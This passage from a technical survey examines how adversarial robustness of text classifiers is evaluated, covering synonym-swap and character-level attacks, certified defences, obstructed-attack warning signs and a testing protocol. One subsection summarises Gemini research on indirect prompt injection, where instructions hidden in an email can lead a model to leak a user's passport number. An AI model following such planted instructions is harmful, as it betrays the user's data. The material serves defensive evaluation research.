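| Interval bounds, convolutional network | IMDb | Any number of words, from up to eight neighbours each, after filtering | 74.2% |
| SAFER, convolutional network | IMDb | Any number of words, from all synonyms above a similarity threshold | 81.16% |
| SAFER, BERT | IMDb | The same | 87.35% |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | AG News | Any five words, to anything | Above 50% |

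DNE and ASCC don't appear in the table because they have only accuracy under attack.

Even the IMDb rows are not directly comparable, because the synonym lists differ. When Ye and colleagues reran both earlier methods on their own list, the method of Jia and colleagues certified 79.74% of the reviews, and the one from *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) certified 78.74%. SAFER's lead with the same kind of network was therefore 1.4 points, although the table suggests seven. On Amazon reviews the lead was larger, 24.92% against 14.00%.

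Interval bounds have worked much less well on BERT. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) got no usable result from them, because the ranges widened exponentially with the network's depth. Its method, CISS, certified 76.45% of IMDb reviews, about seven points more than the next-best method in its comparison. SAFER had reported a higher figure two years earlier, but the settings may differ.

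Some of the published masking certificates seem to overstate robustness. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related defence, lists the number of changed words that RanMASK can withstand on at least half of the AG News texts. It gives one word at 40% masking, two at 60% and five at 90%. But at 40% masking, each word remains visible in 60% of the copies. An attacker who changes one word could in principle control a majority of the votes, so RanMASK's condition cannot hold. The 60% entry fails the same check, but the 90% entry passes.

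*MaskPure* also claims greater efficiency because it reaches its highest certificate, two words, at 60% masking. In the same table, RanMASK also certifies two words at 60% masking, with higher accuracy (95.7% compared with 94.0%), and certifies five at 90%. *MaskPure* acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to ranking documents for a search, and aims to certify that changing a limited number of words cannot manipulate the ranking.

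Misspellings are harder to cover with a list. Jia and colleagues say interval bounds could handle them in principle, but that each word has many more possible typos than synonyms. Ye and colleagues suggest adding a generic "unknown word" marker to every list, which they call a naive solution and leave to future work. RanMASK's certificate already covers misspellings that keep the number of words the same, but not typos that split a word in two or join two together. *Text-CRS* (2023) proposes a more general framework for certifying text classifiers.

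### Should a defender know the attacker's list?

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers assume the defender doesn't know the attacker's synonyms, and report accuracy on that basis. A spammer can use a different thesaurus, and defences that had the attacker's list in the benchmark scored much higher than they would have without it.

Dong and colleagues used the same public list as Jia and colleagues so that readers could compare the two defences fairly. An agreed list also fixes the set of allowed texts, so readers can compare certified accuracy with accuracy under attack, as with the 74.2% and 75.0% above. Without an agreed list, a new defence can score higher simply because its list is shorter or easier.

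The choice of list can still decide which defence appears best. On AG News under TextFooler, RanMASK with averaged logits kept 37.9% accuracy. SAFER, DNE and ASCC, which depend on a synonym list, all beat that figure when they used the attacker's list, but all fell below it when they used a separate one.

Testing with a shared list is a sound way to compare training methods, but it gives only weak evidence that a classifier will withstand attackers in actual use. Results with a separate list are more relevant to that question, although the weak GloVe list may make the defences look worse than they need to. A better experiment would give the defender a carefully made list and attack with several others of similar quality. It should also report how many of each attacker's synonyms the defender had covered, to show how quickly protection declines as the lists overlap less.

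## How the rules set for the attacker change the result

The same classifier can look robust or fragile depending on the rules set for the attacker. A synonym list determines which words the attacker may use. Evaluators must also decide how many words may change, how closely the new text must resemble the original, and how often the attacker may query the classifier.

In the film review from the earlier sections, "a truly great film", the attack has to replace two of the four words to get a negative label. If the rules let it change at most 30% of the words, it can replace only one, and the review counts as correctly classified. The attack fails because the rules exclude "a really grand film", not because the search missed it. If the limit is 50%, the attack can replace both words, and the same classifier labels the review negative.

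### Four limits in one benchmark

Li and colleagues imposed four limits on every attack in their benchmark because earlier papers had used such different settings that their results were not comparable.

| Limit | Setting | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the altered text to the original | At least 0.84 | People should not notice a change in meaning |
| Replacements considered per word | At most 50 | Longer lists contain more words that aren't synonyms, and accuracy falls little beyond 50 |
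| Share of words changed | At most 30% on AG News, 10% on IMDb | Heavy changes make the text less similar, and some attacks change every word |
| Queries per text | At most 50 times the number of words | A practical attack has to be efficient, and the benchmark has to finish |

Similarity was measured as the cosine similarity between the two texts' vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. The lower percentage for IMDb still allows more changes per text because the reviews are longer. An average review of 208 words can have up to 20 changes, while an average news report of 44 words can have up to 13.

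The first three limits define the set of allowed texts, so they affect the classifier's true worst-case accuracy. The query cap affects only how much of that set the attack can search. With 13 words changed and 50 possible replacements for each, an average news report has more than 10³² possible versions before the similarity check, and an attack can test 2,200 of them under the cap.

A greedy attack rarely needs as many queries as the cap allows. On IMDb, TextFooler averaged 488 queries per review against undefended BERT and 1,702 against SAFER, while the cap for an average review is 10,400. The cap matters more for attacks that search widely. Li and colleagues tried two attacks that keep a population of candidate texts, but left them out because they were slow and performed poorly within the cap. The cap would also restrict an attack that repeats its queries to average out a defence's random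 noise.

Some of the reasons for these rules have more to do with fairness to defenders than with what real attackers do. Li and colleagues limit the share of changed words partly because defences find unlimited changes too hard to resist, and they argue that almost no model stays accurate against an attack with a huge number of queries. Such limits make sense in a benchmark, since defences that all score close to zero are impossible to rank, but a real spammer has no reason to stop at changing 10% of the words.

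The limits may also favour defended classifiers. Li and colleagues chose the synonym and word limits based on how they affected the accuracy of undefended BERT. When Jin and colleagues attacked undefended BERT on IMDb, they changed 6.1% of the words on average, so a 10% limit would still allow most of those attacks. Attacks on a defended classifier may need more changes. If so, the same limit would block more of them and make the defence's gain look larger.

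### The same defences without the limits

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* states in a footnote that Li and colleagues weakened their attacks with these constraints, and that its own experiments did not use them. Both papers tested several of the same methods with BERT on IMDb, and the table compares the methods' accuracy under TextFooler.

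| Method | Li and colleagues, with limits | Moon and colleagues, default settings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 5.9% | −4.4 |
| FreeLB | 29.4% | 10.5% | −18.9 |
| SAFER | 39.5% | 23.8% | −15.7 |
| InfoBERT | 19.2% | 26.4% | +7.2 |
| Training on adversarial examples | 19.0% | 32.0% | +13.0 |

The first three rows are consistent with the limits mainly helping defended classifiers. Without the limits, FreeLB's gain over undefended BERT shrinks from 19.1 points to 4.6, and SAFER's from 29.2 to 17.9. The limit on the share of words changed is probably responsible. TextFooler's own settings already include the 0.84 threshold and the 50 replacements, so both papers probably used them, and the query cap seldom affects a greedy attack.

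Removing a limit gives TextFooler more options, which can't raise the same classifier's score, yet the scores in the last two rows rose. Other differences between the experiments must have raised them, by 13 points in one case. Effects of that size could also account for much of the fall in the scores for FreeLB and SAFER.

There are several possible explanations. Moon and colleagues trained each of these defences with three random seeds and reported the best result, which matters a great deal for FreeLB and InfoBERT. They cut every text to 256 tokens, which is shorter than many reviews. For the last row, they added 9,583 adversarial examples to the training set, and a different number would have produced a different classifier. For SAFER, Li and colleagues averaged the logits of 16 altered copies of each review. Moon and colleagues list SAFER as no slower than an undefended network at prediction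 time, so they may have used far fewer copies.

The comparison is therefore only suggestive. Measuring the effect of the limits would require training each classifier once and attacking it twice, with and without them.

### Spelling correctors and the letters an attacker may change

A better-controlled comparison exists for misspellings. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, placed a spelling corrector in front of a classifier. The corrector is a small network that reads the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. It receives each word in three parts:

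- the first letter
- the last letter
- a count of the letters in between, in no particular order

The corrector therefore cannot distinguish "beautiful" from "beuatiful". If it doesn't recognise a word, it can leave the word unchanged, use a second network with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a".

Pruthi and colleagues based their restrictions on the attacker on studies in which people could still read words with jumbled inner letters if the first and last letters stayed in place. The attacker could swap two neighbouring inner letters, drop one, add one, or replace one with the letter on an adjacent key. It could not change first or last letters, common function words, or words of fewer than four letters.

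The table shows BERT's accuracy on short film-review sentences when the attack could use any of the four edits. The corrector is the version that substitutes a neutral word.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The attack tried every allowed single edit until one changed the label, so 75.0% is the true worst-case accuracy for the tested sentences under these rules, and the gain after one edit does not come from an obstructed search. The two-edit figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because the attack chose its first edit greedily and could have missed a pair of edits that would have changed the label.

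The corrector helps by reducing the number of different texts the attacker can send to the classifier. Pruthi and colleagues define a corrector's sensitivity as the number of distinct outputs that a set of misspellings can produce. The version with the neutral word got more words wrong than the version with the second network (10.6% compared with 6.9%), but it protected BERT slightly better because its sensitivity was lower.

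#### Lifting the restrictions

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested what happens when an attacker ignores these rules. Their attack, Charmer, can insert, delete or replace any character, including spaces and punctuation. It works as follows:

1. Treat the text as a row of characters with an empty slot before, between and after them. "Film" has four letters and five slots, which gives nine positions.
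2. Put a space in each position in turn, or remove the space if there already is one, and record how much this helps a wrong label.
3. Take the 20 most promising positions and try every available character in each, as well as deletion.
4. Keep the best result. If the label hasn't changed, start again from the new text, up to a set number of edits.

Charmer measures progress by the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. It also ranks the positions again after every edit, whereas TextFooler ranks the words only once.

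Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against a newly trained version of the spelling corrector. They also attacked a 2020 defence by Jones and colleagues, which groups similar words and gives the classifier the group instead of the word. They summarised the restrictions in earlier tests as five rules, then removed one at a time. The table gives the attack's success rate with up to ten edits.

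| What the attack may do | Spelling corrector | Word groups |
|---|---|---|
| Follow all five rules | 70.34% | 0.96% |
| Also edit the same word twice | 74.09% | 5.46% |
| Also edit words of fewer than four letters | 74.61% | 0.96% |
| Also edit last letters | 93.91% | 71.72% |
| Also edit first letters | 98.58% | 88.93% |
| Also use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.22% | 98.09% |
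| Ignore all five rules | 100% | 100% |

The word groups look almost perfect under the full rules, but almost useless when the attacker may also type a space or a punctuation mark. Abad Rocamora and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness. The proof of concept is convincing because it used the same classifiers in every row, unlike the IMDb comparison.

The corrector's design explains which rules matter most. It relies on each word's first and last letters, which the rules had forbidden the attacker to change. It also predicts one word for each string between spaces, so it cannot rejoin a word the attacker has split in two.

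Even with all five rules applied, the corrector did worse here than in its designers' test. The attack's 70.34% success rate leaves about 26% accuracy, compared with 68.0% after two edits in the earlier test. Charmer could make more edits than the earlier attack, and the five rules don't limit replacements to adjacent keys.

With no rules, Charmer needed an average of 1.28 edits to fool the classifier with the corrector and 1.47 to fool BERT without it. The corrector may therefore make some attacks slightly easier, possibly by turning a damaged word into a different real word that misleads the classifier more than the misspelling would. The two averages also cover slightly different sets of texts, because the corrector lowered clean accuracy from 92.43% to 88.53%.

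A defender could justify the rules on the grounds that they keep every word readable, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that a reader can lose one word and still understand the sentence, and that real attackers do insert spaces. Their unrestricted attack also made fewer edits than the restricted one, which averaged 2.08 edits against the corrector, so the looser rules did not lead to heavier changes in this case.

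#### Letters or words

Training a classifier against letter edits does little to help it resist word swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on film-review sentences, using adversarial examples either from Charmer, limited to one letter edit, or from TextGrad, a gradient-based attack that replaces words. They trained each version five times.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Success of one-edit Charmer | Success of TextFooler |
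|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
| With Charmer | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| With TextGrad | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

The defence in the second row would look best if an evaluation allowed only misspellings, and the one in the third row would look best if it allowed only word swaps. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that training with TextGrad makes a classifier easier to fool with letter edits. But the difference is 3.32 points and the five runs had a spread of 4.87, so it could be due to chance.

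### Attacking the detector instead of the classifier

The rules of an evaluation also define what counts as a success. Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags suspicious texts for a human moderator. An ordinary attack succeeds if it fools the classifier without setting off the detector. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) reverses both conditions. Its attack sets off the detector while the classifier still gives the right label, so that moderators waste time and stop trusting the detector.

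RedHerring deletes each word in turn to find the one that most affects the classifier's confidence. It then uses BERT to suggest words that could go next to that word and tries them one by one. The search stops if an added word makes the detector report an attack and leaves the label correct. Otherwise, the attack keeps the added word that moved the detector's output furthest and goes on to the next position.

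Rusert tested three detectors, all of which work by observing the classifier:

- **WDR** deletes each word, records how the logits change and passes the changes to a second classifier trained to recognise attacks.
- **FGWS** replaces rare words with common synonyms and reports an attack if the probability of the predicted label falls by more than 0.05.
- **UAPAD** adds a fixed disturbance to the input and reports an attack if the label changes.

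Suppose that RedHerring changes "a truly great film" to "a truly great sublime film", and the classifier gives the new text a 0.982 probability of being positive (a logit gap of 4.0). FGWS replaces the rare word "sublime" with a common one, which lowers the probability to 0.924 (a gap of 2.5). The fall of 0.058 is just enough for FGWS to flag the review as adversarial, although the review is as favourable as before and the classifier labels it correctly.

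The table shows how many points of detection accuracy were lost, averaged over three classifiers for each dataset.

| Detector | AG News | IMDb | Rotten Tomatoes | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDR | 26.4 | 20.3 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| FGWS | 48.4 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 59.7 |
| UAPAD | 45.3 | 20.5 | 48.9 | 41.3 |

The figure for individual classifiers ranged from 12.1 to 77.4 points. The classifiers' own accuracy stayed the same or rose, with an average gain of 3 to 8 points depending on the detector. The attack rejects any added word that would produce a wrong label, so this gain doesn't indicate greater robustness.

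These losses depend on how one scores an alarm. Rusert counts every alarm on a RedHerring text as false. But an attacker did alter the text, so a detector meant to flag altered texts has arguably worked correctly. The scoring makes more sense if the detector is meant to find texts that have fooled the classifier, since RedHerring texts have not.

A small human study supports Rusert's reading. Three annotators saw each text with the classifier's label and the detector's output, and judged whether an attack was under way. Their majority judgement matched the detector's output on 87% of unaltered texts and 67% of texts altered by the PWWS attack, but on only 41% of RedHerring texts. These percentages are rough because each group had only 40 texts and the annotators agreed only fairly well.

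Rusert also proposes a simple remedy, which is to check the classifier's confidence before accepting the detector's result. An ordinary attack usually lowers that confidence, while RedHerring doesn't. With a confidence threshold of about 0.9 on AG News, FGWS's accuracy on RedHerring texts rose from 34.9% to 82.6%, but its accuracy on PWWS texts fell from 96.8% to 88.9%.

Those figures come from attacks that ignore the check. An attacker who knew about it could add words that lower the confidence below 0.9 without changing the label. Someone trying to fool the classifier could instead keep changing the text until the classifier gave a wrong label with high confidence. The check would also help little with the overconfident classifiers described earlier, whose confidence is close to 1 for nearly every text.

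Retraining the detector helped less. Rusert trained WDR on RedHerring's texts and attacked it again on Rotten Tomatoes. WDR's accuracy rose by 5.4 to 8.8 points but stayed below 17% with all three classifiers tested.

### When a stronger attack breaks the meaning

Looser rules also give an attack more ways to change a text's meaning. Replacing one letter turns "this is now funny" into "this is not funny". A classifier that then changes its label from positive to negative is correct, but the evaluation records a successful attack. The rules of Pruthi and colleagues would forbid this edit, both because "now" has only three letters and because the edit changes the last one. When a defence fails after such limits are removed, the classifier may therefore have responded correctly to a change in meaning.

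There is good evidence that word-swapping attacks often change a text's meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Hou and colleagues, who designed TextGrad, found that 56.5% of their attacks did so. In the human study described at the start, Garg and Ramakrishnan also found that some of the reviews TextFooler altered had changed in meaning or become unclear.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Let C be the clean accuracy, A the accuracy under attack, and s the share of successful attacks that changed the correct label. If we count those texts as correctly classified,

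corrected accuracy = A + s × (C − A)

The result probably overstates the classifier's robustness, because an attack stops at its first success and might have found a valid text if it had continued.

Garg and Ramakrishnan's annotators gave the expected label 7 to 17 points less often to TextFooler's reviews than to the originals, which suggests that s is between 0.07 and 0.17. Even if s were 0.17, the 13.6% accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured for BERT on IMDb would rise only to 26.7%, so changes in meaning can't explain most of the fall from 90.9%. But they could easily determine which of two defences scores higher when the scores are a few points apart, especially if the attack has to change more words to fool one of them.

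#### A genetic attack with fewer constraints

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) shows the choice between strength and validity particularly clearly. Its attack, GAversary, evolves a population of altered texts, like the genetic attack in the previous section, and picks the words to replace at random. The replacements are chosen to suit the surrounding context, but the attack sets no minimum similarity and doesn't require the same part of speech.

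The table compares it with BAE and A2T on undefended BERT.

| Texts and attack | Accuracy left | Words changed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BAE | 36.49% | 13.73% | 0.85 |
| Film reviews, A2T | 59.76% | 12.03% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, GAversary | 19.51% | 20.74% | 0.84 |
| AG News, BAE | 81.55% | 7.28% | 0.93 |
| AG News, A2T | 82.86% | 7.70% | 0.91 |
| AG News, GAversary | 73.17% | 12.26% | 0.88 |

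GAversary changed about 1.5 to 2 times as many words as the other attacks across all the classifiers tested. Its average similarity on film reviews was at the minimum that Li and colleagues allowed. If the two papers measured similarity the same way, the benchmark would probably have rejected a large share of GAversary's texts. The query cap would have been less of a problem, since GAversary averaged 133 queries per film review and 218 per news report.

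Clean accuracy on the film reviews was 84.24%, so GAversary fooled the classifier on 64.7% of all texts and BAE on 47.8%. If all of BAE's texts were valid, GAversary would be the stronger attack only if at least 74% of its successes were valid. Singh and colleagues did not ask people to check the texts' validity, so we can't tell whether GAversary reaches 74%.

Their published examples suggest that the problem isn't limited to GAversary. In one sentence, GAversary changed three words. It replaced "tears" with "crying", which keeps the sense, but also turned "over the screen" into "over per screen", which isn't English. BAE changed four words in the same sentence, including "tears" to "greed" and "sorrow" to "humor". So an attack that changes fewer words on average can still do more damage to the meaning of a particular text.

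A change in meaning also doesn't always change the correct label. Singh and colleagues found that the attacks often swapped names, such as replacing Melbourne with another Australian city. This makes a news report false but doesn't change its topic, so a classifier that moves it to another category is still wrong. The 56.5% figure for TextGrad concerns meaning, and the share of texts whose correct label changed could be much lower.

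Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for testing in high-stakes fields where exposing weaknesses matters more than natural wording. This use is reasonable, but they attacked only undefended classifiers, so their results don't show whether any defence would fail under the looser rules.

The objection is weaker for misspellings. Pruthi and colleagues had people read 50 reviews that had been altered under the strict rules on letters and had fooled a classifier. Of these, 48 kept their original sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered reviews. Charmer's unrestricted edits are few, but they could include changing "now" to "not", and a sentence encoder could still give the altered text a high similarity score. Asking people to label texts produced with each rule removed would show which of the five rules preserve meaning and which mainly protect the corrector.

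## Tests that separate a real gain from an obstructed attack

Each weak defence described so far failed a different test. Image researchers have tried to turn such tests into general checks, starting with Athalye and colleagues, who listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. Some of these signs mean little on text, and a defence can rely on obfuscated gradients without showing any of them, yet later papers have often treated their absence as proof that a gain is real.

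### Five warning signs

Each sign is a result that shouldn't occur if the attack is working properly. For example, an attack that takes many gradient steps should do at least as well as one that takes a single step. If it does worse, its search has probably got stuck.

The results of word-swapping attacks can contain a similar clue, even though these attacks don't take gradient steps. When the classifier's scores are flat, TextFooler keeps a replacement only if it flips the label, so almost all of its successful attacks should change just one word. If the defence has really improved the classifier, more of the attacks that still succeed should need to change several words. Comparing the number of changed words with the number for an undefended classifier requires no extra queries.

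For image classifiers, it's also suspicious when an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients beats one that does, because an attacker with access to the gradients can run either attack. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training showed this pattern in its original evaluation, where accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but 67% on examples transferred from another model.

This comparison is misleading on text, where gradients are a poor guide to word swaps even without a defence. Ren and colleagues found that a gradient-based search did much worse than one that measured each swap's actual effect. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also found no advantage in using gradients to rank words. A more useful comparison for text is between attacks that use the classifier's scores and attacks that don't. If a label-only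 attack or a set of transferred examples beats a similar score-based attack, the scores are probably obstructing the score-based attack.

Another sign of an obstructed attack is that random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random changes to each image. But on text, unguided changes can beat a guided search even when nothing obstructs the search. Chen and colleagues generated at least 100 altered versions of each text at each level of change and tested them on ordinary RoBERTa classifiers. The table gives one set of results at the lowest level of change, where clean accuracy was 95.3%.

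| How the versions were made | Versions classified correctly, on average | Texts with every version classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed rules, with no information from the classifier | 90.1% | 35.5% |
| Guided by the classifier's scores | 71.7% | 66.3% |

A typical guided version did more damage, but the unguided versions fooled the classifier at least once on far more texts, probably because they varied more while the guided ones kept changing the same important words. Random sampling is therefore worth running as an attack on text, but its success indicates masking only if its advantage over the guided search is larger on the defended classifier than on an undefended one.

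The last two signs concern the limits on the attacker. The attack's success rate should rise as the limits loosen and reach 100% when there are none, since the attacker could then replace a good review with a bad one. Both signs apply to text, but TextFooler remains limited even without its cap on changed words, because it can use only its own synonyms and the result must pass its similarity filter.

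A curve of accuracy against the amount of change is therefore easier to interpret than the result of a single unlimited attack. In the results above, the share of texts that survived every guided version fell from 66.3% at a level of 0.05 to 29.7% at 0.2 and 5.8% at 0.6. If the curve flattens early, either the search has stopped making progress or it has run out of permitted replacements.

### A defence that shows none of the signs

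The list can fail even on images. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), a defence whose designers had reported none of the five signs. PNI adds random noise inside a network each time it runs:

noisy value = v + α × η

Here v is a weight or an intermediate result, and η is random noise scaled to the spread of the values around v. The network learns α, the strength of the noise, during adversarial training.

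Popovic and colleagues attacked two kinds of image network, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, with and without PNI, using ten steps of projected gradient descent. They then attacked the PNI networks again, averaging each gradient over 25 random draws of the noise for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table shows accuracy under attack for the version of PNI that adds noise to the weights and learns one noise strength per group of weights.

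| Network and perturbation limit | Without PNI | PNI, ordinary attack | PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

Under the ordinary attack, PNI seems to add between 2.5 and 9.7 points. When the attack averages its gradients, each PNI network does worse than the same network without PNI. The other versions of PNI that Popovic and colleagues tested show the same reversal.

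PNI probably avoided the warning signs because its noise weakened different attacks without changing which was stronger. On ResNet-50 at the smaller limit, accuracy was 77.60% under a single-step attack and 70.26% under the ten-step attack, which is the normal order. Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report for the full checklist instead of repeating all five checks, but the ten-step attack was stronger on every network they tested.

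They don't explain why PNI ended up worse than no noise at all. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding a new defence to adversarial training often gives less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training can't reliably find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist strong ones. PNI's noise may have weakened its training in this way.

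Athalye and colleagues warned that their signs might not cover every case. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the list, but say even this may miss some cases. A noise-based text defence such as AdvFooler could pass a checklist for the same reason as PNI, because noise can slow several score-based attacks at once.

### Attacks designed for the defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a much longer checklist, but describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" and advises readers not to follow it mechanically. It puts more weight on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after studying how the defence works. The tester should ask why existing attacks might fail and change them accordingly.

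They also assume that the attacker knows the method. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Fresh random choices for each prediction meet both conditions, so SAFER may keep its random draws secret. A private synonym list is a poor secret because replacing it would usually mean retraining the classifier.

Surviving a weak adaptive attack doesn't show that a defence works. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The same researchers examined thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering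 how to adapt it to their own.

The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced and used known techniques. They usually relied mainly on a better objective, the quantity that an attack tries to raise or lower. An objective can be easy to optimise but still unsuitable if reaching its best value doesn't guarantee that the classifier mislabels the input. No single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

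Researchers often test text classifiers by running a library's attacks with default settings. Even an attack deliberately adapted to a defence can miss part of it. Wang, Bao and colleagues, for example, averaged over a defence's random rewriting but did not try to evade its detector.

The problem persists in image research. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in a newer defence, and again attributed the problem more to incomplete testing than to a lack of techniques. It also points out that researchers had tried and wrongly dismissed the ideas behind adversarial training before others made them work, so a defence's failure is not always a reason to abandon its underlying idea.

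#### The Gemini tests

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Google's Gemini language models. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, and the model may follow them, for example by sending the attacker the user's passport number. This task differs from classification, but judging a defence by whether an attack search succeeds poses the same difficulty in both.

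The researchers tested eight defences against three attacks, each in a fixed and an adaptive version. For the fixed version, they developed the hidden instructions on an undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. For the adaptive version, they developed the instructions with the defence in place. The adaptive version did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack.

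In the other eight, the instructions from the undefended model worked better. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model was still vulnerable but gave the search poor feedback, much as happens with obfuscated gradients. An evaluation should therefore test the instructions from both models and use the more successful set.

A stored collection of attacks can be even more misleading. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts containing instructions developed against Gemini 2.0. These succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5, which had received extra adversarial training. The researchers then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5, and the strongest succeeded 94.6% of the time on a calendar task. The tests covered different tasks, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% isn't an exact measure of the error, but Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the model's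 robustness if they had used only the stored prompts.

The training brought some real improvement. On an email task, the strongest of the three adaptive attacks succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

### A protocol for text classifiers

The table lists nine tests based on the failures in earlier sections. Some detect obstructed attacks, while others detect gains that depend on a particular synonym list, set of limits or training run.

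| Test | Failure it can expose | Access the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the temperature before attacking | Confidence so extreme that the scores barely change | Logits, or probabilities without heavy rounding, and labelled texts |
| Average the logits of altered copies instead of counting votes | Vote shares that stay flat until the label changes | Logits for each copy |
| Repeat each query and average the scores | Random noise that hides which change helped | Scores and a large number of queries |
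| Run a decision-based attack | Scores that hide errors the labels still reveal | Predicted labels |
| Transfer examples from an undefended model | Errors that a direct search can't find | Predicted labels and a similar model |
| Remove the attack's limits one at a time | Protection that depends on the rules of the test | Whatever the attack normally reads, and people to check the altered texts |
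| Search short texts exhaustively | Errors that a greedy search misses | Predicted labels and a large number of queries |
| Withhold the attacker's synonyms from the defender | Protection that covers only the listed words | The ability to retrain the defence with another list |
| Repeat training with several seeds | A gain that comes from one lucky run | Training code, data and computing time |

Calibration and logit averaging are good first tests because neither requires retraining. But a defence may obstruct attacks in more than one way, so testers sometimes need to combine tests. Suppose a classifier is both noisy and extremely overconfident. If almost every run gives the predicted label a probability of 1, averaging the probabilities over 200 runs still gives about 1. The tester should instead average the logits and rescale them before converting them to probabilities.

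The tester should classify each altered text again with the original defence, whatever method found it, and repeat this several times if the defence is randomised. Athalye and colleagues, for example, sometimes counted an altered image as a successful attack only if the classifier got it wrong ten times out of ten.

#### Making the indirect tests stronger

When an attack on a randomised defence fails, Carlini and colleagues suggest holding the random choices fixed and running the attack again. If it still fails, the attack may contain a mistake. Once the attack works, the tester can gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection it adds.

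They consider decision-based (label-only) attacks slow but harder to obstruct by accident than other attacks. They also warn that the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 performed poorly on randomised models. A failed label-only attack on RanMASK would therefore be weak evidence that the errors are gone, particularly if the attack never repeated a query.

Transferred examples work best when the source model is as similar as possible to the defended one and is trained on the same data. Carlini and colleagues recommend using examples that the source model mislabels with high confidence, or that fool several source models at once. To produce such examples with TextFooler, a tester would have to keep the attack running after the label first changes.

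#### How far exhaustive search can go

For images, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random changes on about 100 inputs. With a short text, a similar number of queries can cover every allowed version. Take a sentence of 20 words with 50 possible replacements for each. The number of versions with at most two changed words is

1 + (20 × 50) + (190 × 50²) = 476,001

because there are 190 ways to choose two words from 20. Testing all of them gives a definite answer for that sentence under those rules, provided that the classifier isn't random. Allowing three changes adds another 142.5 million versions, so the method soon becomes impractical.

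Exhaustive search can also test an attack. With short texts, a tester could use it to identify sentences that have adversarial examples, then count how many of them the faster attack breaks. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a similar test for attacks on image defences. The test builds a new two-category problem from the defended classifier so that adversarial examples are certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds them. An attack that finds none is too weak to support a claim of robustness.

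#### Checking validity and combining results

Removing limits on the attack requires the most care, because the additional successes may be texts whose meaning has changed. Chen and colleagues asked people to judge the output of three attacks, and only 20.0% to 31.5% of the altered texts were judged valid. They count a text as invalid if its meaning changed, even if its correct label did not, so fewer of the successes may be false than these figures suggest.

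The RobTest toolkit measures accuracy at several levels of change to the text and gives more weight to the lighter ones, on the grounds that light changes are more likely to preserve the meaning. This is a reasonable way to summarise the accuracy curve, although even a one-letter change can reverse a text's meaning.

Athalye and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues both recommend combining attacks text by text, so that a text counts as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Two attacks that each leave 40% accuracy could together leave anything from 0% to 40%, depending on how many of the same texts they break, so separate scores can make a defence look much stronger than it is. The combined score is meaningful only if the attacks follow the same rules.

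Retraining with several seeds provides information that no attack on one classifier can, so researchers should publish the average and the range across runs.

### What researchers usually run

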